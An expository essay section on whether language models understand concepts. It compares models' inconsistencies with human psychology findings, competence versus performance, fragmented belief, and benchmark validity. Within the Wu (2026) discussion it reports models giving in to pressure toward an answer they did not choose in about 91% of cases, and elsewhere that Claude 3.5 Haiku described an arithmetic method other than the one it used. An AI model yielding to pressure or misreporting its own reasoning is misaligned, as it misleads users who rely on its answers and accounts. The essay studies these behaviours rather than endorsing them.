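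The experiment partly resembles generator–validator tests. When a model checks its answer in a separate query, the query doesn't identify the answer as the model's own, so no deception is needed. But the people in the experiment held a false belief about what they had answered, while Li and colleagues didn't tell ChatGPT that it had given a different answer to 7 + 8. People also contradicted themselves on harder problems, of which they solved about 58%. The experiment shows that people can reject an argument they wrote earlier, but it gives no reason to expect them to reject their own easy answers as often as the models of 2023 did.

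Models also respond differently to an answer depending on who they are told wrote it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model tended to stick with an earlier answer when the prompt presented it as the model's own. This tendency almost disappeared when the prompt attributed the same answer to another model.

For a fairer human baseline, people would write examples of a concept and later judge them, without being deceived. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models this way on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging examples they had intended as valid and 0.67 when judging examples they had intended as invalid. The study includes no human results, although most of its tests would be easy to give to people.

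### Defending a choice one didn't make

People also accept answers that aren't theirs. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot replies and pick the better one, a common way of collecting training data for language models. Right after four of the comparisons, Wu showed each person the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They failed to report 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

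One participant had chosen a reply that explained how the name "morning star" might have passed from Venus to Lucifer. The reply swapped in for it claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu then told 15 models, after they had chosen a reply, that they had preferred the other one. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. Each model's choice and reasons were still in its prompt, whereas the people had to rely on memory because they saw neither their earlier choice nor the two replies side by side. This could explain why the models seemed far better than people at identifying their own choices.

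When the models first answered with only a letter and no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Only four of the 15 models became significantly worse, and six still caught nearly every false claim, although the paper's abstract describes a surge of this size as if it were general. Pressure swayed the models much more easily. When Wu correctly named a model's choice but pushed for the other reply, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. The people faced no such pressure, so there is no human figure to compare.

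Motivation also complicates the human result. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who reported none at the time could describe the trick afterward. People doing paid online work may notice that something is wrong and decide it isn't worth mentioning, but that doesn't explain why a model fails to object.

### Skill without explanation

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent showed in 1984 that the ability to control a system can come apart from the ability to answer questions about it. Their participants ran a simulated sugar factory by choosing the size of its workforce, and tried to keep output at a target. The program computed

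output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a random −1, 0 or 1,

in suitable units, but participants didn't see this formula. It is harder to learn than it looks, because the same decision has different effects at different times. With a workforce of 9, output stays near 9 if it was 9 before, but jumps to about 12 if it was 6.

Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked. Instruction improved their answers but not their control of the factory, unless they also had to give reasons aloud as they made decisions. Overall, the people who ran the factory better were worse at answering the questions.

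The practiced group resembles Ryle's clever cook, while the instructed group more closely matches the knowing–doing gap. Like Gemma 2 in the bandit game, the instructed participants had learned something relevant that their actions didn't reflect. But they had to remember the instructions and apply them at every step. Giving reasons aloud also helped them, whereas Gemma 2 already had its reasons written out.

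People can also give a false explanation of a simple choice. In an experiment Wu describes, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences in quality that didn't exist. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by one method and described another.

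Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) found that people also overestimate how well they can explain things. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), participants felt they knew how things such as zippers and bicycles work, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

The illusion of explanatory depth is a mismatch between confidence and ability, so it isn't one of the four gaps in models. It is relevant here because people can correct it by trying to explain something. People who try to explain a zipper learn how little they know about zippers and can remember that the next day, whereas a model keeps no such memory between separate queries.

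### The knowing–doing gap in companies

The phrase "knowing–doing gap" became popular through business research. In *The Knowing-Doing Gap* (2000), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton of Stanford asked why companies so often fail to do what their own managers know would improve results. They relied mainly on case studies of firms. The causes they described included treating talk as a substitute for action, fear of punishment for mistakes, and competition between colleagues who should have been cooperating.

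Researchers on language models use the phrase "knowing-doing gap" more narrowly, for a gap within a single model. Schmied and colleagues credit the observation to *BALROG* and one other paper from 2024. Pfeffer and Sutton's explanations for the gap in organizations mostly don't apply to models. A manager who keeps quiet about a bad plan may be protecting a career, and the person who knows what to do often lacks the power to do it. Neither explanation fits Gemma 2 in the bandit game, where one model worked without colleagues and both computed the scores and chose the button.

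## Whether incoherence shows a lack of understanding

A manager who keeps quiet about a bad plan can still know it is bad. Most of Gick and Holyoak's unprompted students didn't think of applying the general's story to the tumor, but we would still say they understood the story. Mancoridis and colleagues, however, hold that some combinations of right and wrong answers could not come from any way a person might interpret a concept, and that a model that gives such a combination only appears to understand the concept.

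### The argument from exams

Mancoridis and colleagues concluded that the failures they found invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding. Their argument depends on the keystone theory. If a keystone detects only human misunderstandings, a model that misunderstands in some other way can pass, so passing is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long promoted a similar idea, according to the blog post *Performance and Competence*. Brooks thinks that when a machine does something intellectually demanding, we can't assume it can do many other demanding things, as we can with a person.

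Mancoridis and colleagues write that exams built for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Their formal result shows only that matching misunderstandings are enough, and an exam can be valid without them. Take the leap-year keystone, the years 2000 and 2100. Suppose a model thinks that leap years are the years ending in 4. Nobody in the example makes that mistake, but the model would still fail the exam, because it would deny that 2000 was a leap year. What the exam needs is that

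for every f in F_l, if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*,

where F_l is the set of interpretations a model can have, f* is the correct one and S is the exam. Strange mistakes do no harm to the exam as long as each of them leads to a wrong answer on at least one of its questions.

The exam that failed this condition in the benchmark had only one question, which asked for a definition. AP exams also make students work through problems, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. The automatic test is more relevant because it begins with exam questions that a model has answered correctly, but many of the failures it counts may be grading mistakes.

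The benchmark also can't measure how well a correct definition predicts correct use. That would require comparing how well models use concepts they defined correctly with how well they use concepts they defined wrongly, and the models got only 13 of 224 definitions wrong, which is too few for a useful comparison. Because nearly all the definitions were correct, they do little to distinguish models that will use the concepts well from those that won't.

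The premise about people is the weakest part. Mancoridis and colleagues write that potemkins are patterns that humans "by construction, cannot exhibit." If a person can state a rule correctly and still misunderstand it, stating the rule was never a keystone, and a model that does the same has no potemkin in the paper's sense. Deciding whether a given failure is a potemkin therefore requires evidence about people, and the researchers didn't test any.

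*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that human exams assume the candidates haven't seen the questions, whereas a model may have read the entire exam during training. Passing would then prove little about the model's understanding, even if it misunderstood things exactly as students do.

### The parity argument

People sometimes call 798 odd, reject their own arguments or fail to use ideas they have just memorized, yet we still credit them with understanding. To be consistent, it seems we should judge models just as generously. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation," which means judging nonhuman performance against an exaggerated view of human ability. A tester who assumes that no person would define a concept and then misuse it may be making this mistake.

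The parity argument shows that understanding is compatible with some incoherence, but not that it is compatible with any amount. Clara understands haikus and gets only 5% of questions wrong, through haste. A student who defined game-theory concepts correctly and then misclassified 21% of the examples, as the models did, would worry a teacher. But nobody has given students those examples, and people got about 29% of Studdiford and Lupyan's questions about stoves and wagons wrong, so it isn't safe to guess how students would do.

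Failures on easy questions should count as stronger evidence of a lack of understanding than failures on hard ones, because they have fewer other possible explanations. Someone who can find a Nash equilibrium can nearly always say whether 9.90 is more than 9.11. But a question that is easy for people can be hard for a model, for instance because the model receives numbers as tokens.

The pattern of mistakes matters too. A student with a consistent misconception, like Ana's about haikus, at least has a definite idea. Frequent mistakes that follow no rule are worse because they suggest that the student has no settled idea, while rare ones look like slips. By this standard, GPT-4o's frequent disagreements with its own examples are stronger evidence of a lack of understanding than DeepSeek-R1's disagreements with the psychologists.

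If a mistake goes away when a person or model thinks again or gets a hint, the ability was probably already there. This happened with most of the models' easier mistakes in KLEAR.

By this standard, the winter poem is more favorable to GPT-4o than it first appears. Mancoridis and colleagues treat its last answer, that "out" doesn't rhyme with "soft," as part of what makes its behavior inhuman. But if a student wrote a bad rhyme and then admitted that the words don't rhyme, we would probably call the rhyme a slip and ask for a better word. The published exchange ends before GPT-4o is asked for one. If it had then supplied a word that rhymes, it would have looked like someone correcting a careless mistake. If it had kept proposing words that don't rhyme, the charge of incoherence would have been much stronger.

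### How much one gap should count

The parity argument is really about how often those who understand a concept show gaps anyway. Probability gives a clear way to state what depends on this. In an invented example, 15% of those who understand a concept show a gap on a certain test, compared with 60% of those who don't. A gap is then four times as likely without understanding as with it, so by Bayes' rule

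odds against understanding afterward = odds against it beforehand × (0.60 / 0.15).

Suppose a tester was 80% sure that someone understood the concept, so the odds against it were 1 to 4. Finding one gap multiplies those odds by 4 and makes them even, so the tester should then be only 50% sure.

If 40% of those who understand would show a gap, the same observation multiplies the odds by just 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, and the tester should still be 73% sure. The table shows how the tester's confidence changes from 80% in each case:

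| Those who understand and show a gap | Those who don't understand and show a gap | Ratio | After one gap | After two independent gaps | After one test with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 4 | 50% | 20% | 89% |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 73% | 64% | 86% |

A gap is good evidence that a model lacks understanding only if the gap is much more likely without understanding than with it. Failures that are each weak evidence can add up to strong evidence only if they are independent, and often they aren't. Someone who can't count syllables will fail on one haiku after another for the same reason, so ten failures may be hardly more informative than two.

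The ratio also explains why hints and easy questions are useful. They help those who understand to show it, which lowers the first figure. If a hint cut the two figures to 2% and 30%, gaps would be rarer, but finding one would multiply the odds of a lack of understanding by 15. A hint that reveals the answer would be useless, because almost nobody would fail, whether or not they understood.

Nobody knows either figure for models. To estimate the first, researchers would need to find models that understand a concept and count how many show a gap. But they would have to choose those models using some other test of understanding, and the other tests available mostly consist of the same kinds of questions. A teacher can at least compare a student's exam with months of classwork and conversation. Human figures aren't a safe substitute, because models and people can fail the same question for different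 reasons. The calculation also treats understanding as all or nothing, while Perkins considered all understanding partial.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish competence, which is an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. Someone can therefore have an ability but fail to show it. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of native English speakers who occasionally say "swimmed." They know the past tense of "swim," but something prevents them from producing it.

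Psychologists use the distinction to design fairer tests. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, which could mean that they don't know about gravity or that they have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies objects that seemed to float in midair, the babies stared longer than they did at objects resting on a surface, so they apparently did expect things to fall. Fairer tests can also confirm a real difference in ability. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in case only the vocal tract prevented chimpanzees from talking. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

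Firestone argues that comparisons of people and machines need the same care. Image-recognition networks sometimes label a meaningless pattern a "crossword puzzle," which no person would do unprompted. But these networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels, with no option for a picture that shows nothing in particular. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. In another case, nine networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching but did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. People find the second task trivial, and they had the same two answers to choose from as the networks, so Firestone considers this difference a deep one.

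In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) criticize researchers for readily suspecting that a model's success doesn't reflect understanding, but seldom asking whether something unrelated to understanding caused a failure. They describe a study in which people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

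The linguist Roni Katzir has objected that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't fit language models. A tired speaker can recover from a mistake given more time, but a model computes the same probabilities from the same text regardless of how long it has. Katzir concludes that a model's failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy (2023) reply in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that models often correct their errors when the prompt includes examples or when they can write out their reasoning first. Extra time therefore helps a model if it can use that time to compute more.

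Millière and Rathkopf give an example that doesn't involve written reasoning. An experimental model lets the user choose how many times it repeats its internal processing before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model ranked "jars" above "glow sticks," but after more it ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks," higher. The model's parameters and the question hadn't changed, so the first answer didn't show that the model was incapable of solving the problem.

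A model can contain a working method and still give wrong answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which a small network had learned a general way to do modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. Answers it had memorized earlier interfered with the method until further training removed them.

This defense can go too far, because almost any failure has some cause that one could call irrelevant. Millière and Rathkopf require the obstacle to be conceptually independent of the ability in question, but people disagree about which obstacles meet this condition. For example, models do worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet is scrambled. Some researchers conclude that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy, and others that they can't count positions in the alphabet. Which conclusion is right depends on whether counting is part of solving the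 analogy.

Each gap in models raises the same question. Solving for exact probabilities isn't part of knowing what an equilibrium is, so the algebra in the game-theory prompts is a fair excuse for failing them. Syllable counting is a harder case, because nobody can write a haiku on purpose without it. If Ryle was right that knowing a rule is knowing how to follow it, then a defender of the model can't dismiss applying the rule as an irrelevant obstacle and has to name something more specific that went wrong.

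*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a guide to designing benchmarks, recommends checking whether failures correlate with something other than the ability being tested. For example, a tester could check whether a model fails at haikus mainly when they contain words whose syllables are hard to count. The guide also cites work by Phuong and colleagues, who ran tasks repeatedly and found that the highest scores came from outputs the models were unlikely to produce. Such rare successes are weak evidence of competence unless they happen more often than they would by chance, since someone flipping a coin will also occasionally get ten yes/no questions right.

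Millière and Rathkopf also argue against the view that a method unlike the human one can't be real competence. They accept that a model which looked up sums in a huge memorized table wouldn't know how to add, but argue that a model with a general method would, even if no person adds that way. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, similarly recommend asking whether a model's reasoning is human-level rather than human-like. If they are right, the oddness of a model's mistakes isn't in itself a sign of poor understanding. It does make those mistakes harder for an examiner to anticipate.

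### How the form of a question hides an ability

Hu and Levy measured one such obstacle. A model that knows English grammar should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet." Researchers can read these probabilities directly. They can also ask the model which word is more likely to come next, but then the model has to interpret the question and report an answer as well as know the grammar.

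Hu and Levy compared these methods on six models, the largest from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview," and picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The models also judged sentences better when they saw both versions side by side than when they judged each one alone. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

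*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) examines whether such obstacles affect weaker models more. The researchers tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Models wrote their own answers in some tests, while in others the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to fixed options. Hu and Frank also made the same kind of comparison as Hu and Levy, using other material.

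The more demanding form generally lowered scores, and it lowered them significantly more for smaller models on every kind of task except the one that includes the coat problem, so on three of the four. Hu and Frank also tested one model at several stages of its training, and the less demanding form revealed abilities earlier. A gap between two tasks can therefore shrink as models grow simply because larger models handle the form of the questions better.

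These results complicate the generation–understanding gap. Hu and Frank expected choosing among options to be easier than writing an answer, but West and colleagues found that models were better at writing answers. Hu and Frank suggest the difference could come from the deliberately difficult wrong options in West and colleagues' tests. Researchers who want to expose failures will design different options from those who want to find hidden abilities, and the two groups may reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

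Most of the concepts in this literature have no equally direct test. The probability of "are" after a plural subject is an almost pure measure of grammar, but no single probability shows whether a model understands the sunk cost fallacy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports one result beyond grammar, from false-belief tests, in which the task is to predict where a person will look for an object that was moved while the person was away. Models not trained as chatbots may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability.

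### Fragmented belief

Some philosophers think that incoherence is a normal feature of belief. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the railroad ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Nobody would conclude that Lewis, a leading logician, didn't understand "parallel" or "north."

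*Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) uses examples to argue against treating a person's beliefs as a single map that guides everything they do. In one, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when someone asks whether the name was Gretl, she confidently says yes. Both questions depend on the same information. If we say that Lucille believes the name was Gretl, we can't explain why she couldn't answer the first question, and if we say that she doesn't, we can't explain why she could answer the second.

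Egan also describes a friend who, when a power cut turned off the television, went upstairs to check email on a computer that ran on the same power. The friend knew that computers need electricity but didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do. Egan attributes this to people storing information in a form that is available for some purposes and not for others.

The gaps in models look much like these cases. GPT-5.4 could recognize many basketball scores that it couldn't produce, like Lucille with Gretl. An agent that correctly reports a wall but walks into it anyway resembles the friend with the computer. If such patterns are normal in people who plainly have beliefs, a contradiction between two of a model's answers doesn't show that it knows nothing about the matter.

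Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make the idea precise. They represent one state of mind by a family of probability assignments, each tied to a kind of choice. With invented numbers, Lucille might have

P_open(Gretl) = 0.1 and P_yes/no(Gretl) = 0.95,

where the first guides her answers to open questions and the second her answers to yes/no questions. Elga and Rayo also require a local form of coherence, so the theory doesn't allow just anything.

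That restriction matters because one could describe any set of answers, even random ones, by assigning a separate fragment to each question. The description is useful only if a few fragments predict new answers. Lewis's fragments do, since anyone who knew the three beliefs could predict which way he would point from the street and which way from the train. To credit a model with fragmented beliefs, researchers would likewise have to show that it answers consistently within each kind of task.

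In *Against fragmentation*, Norby rejects the approach even for people. He argues that talk of fragments usually doesn't refer to anything psychological and makes our theories neither more accurate nor more explanatory. On his view, saying that Lucille's knowledge is in a fragment just restates that she can recognize the name but can't recall it.

Models also vary in how fragmented their beliefs seem. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asked models many questions about the same case and inferred from the answers what probability each model in effect gave to an event. It then asked each model to state that probability. For the best models, the stated probability alone accounted for more than 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief. Weak models' stated probabilities were much poorer summaries of their inferred beliefs, and those beliefs fit their actions much less well.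 A single set of beliefs may therefore describe the strongest models reasonably well on such questions, but weaker models badly.

### Predicting success on another task

Someone who wants to use a model may only care whether it will succeed at their task, not whether it understands. A gap shows that success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. An agent that correctly identifies an inventory problem but then orders badly loses money, whether the cause is missing competence, an awkward question or a fragmented belief.

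Researchers don't need a theory of understanding to test whether success at one task predicts success at another. They can give the same models both tasks and check whether those that succeed at the first succeed at the second more often than the others do. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), models that had done well on established benchmarks had difficulty with tasks in invented languages. The authors think that some of those benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to, while a critic could reply that the invented languages test a different ability. Either way, the benchmark scores were a poor guide to performance on the new tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) similarly finds that models which score higher on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't necessarily rank higher on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer.

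People nevertheless often use one success to predict another. Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan, who later worked on the potemkin benchmark, studied this with Ashesh Rambachan in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how people revise their expectations after seeing a question answered correctly or incorrectly. A program could predict these revisions, but the models' successes didn't follow the pattern people expected. When mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

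An invented example shows how a stronger model can be worse to rely on. A weak model makes so many obvious mistakes that people trust it with only 20 questions out of 100, and it gets 19 of them right. A stronger model impresses people enough that they trust it with 80 questions, and it gets 70 of them right. If each right answer saves $1 and each wrong one costs $10, the weak model saves $9 overall and the stronger one loses $30. If a wrong answer costs only $1, the stronger model saves $60 and the weak one saves $18.

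Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found a likely source of such misplaced trust. People expected an AI system to do worse on math questions that are harder for humans, but human difficulty was a poor guide to what the system got right. It is usually sensible to infer that a person who answers a hard question can handle an easier one, but with a model it is safer to test the easier question too. For instance, a hospital that wants a model to choose treatments should test it on choosing them, even if it can recite every guideline.
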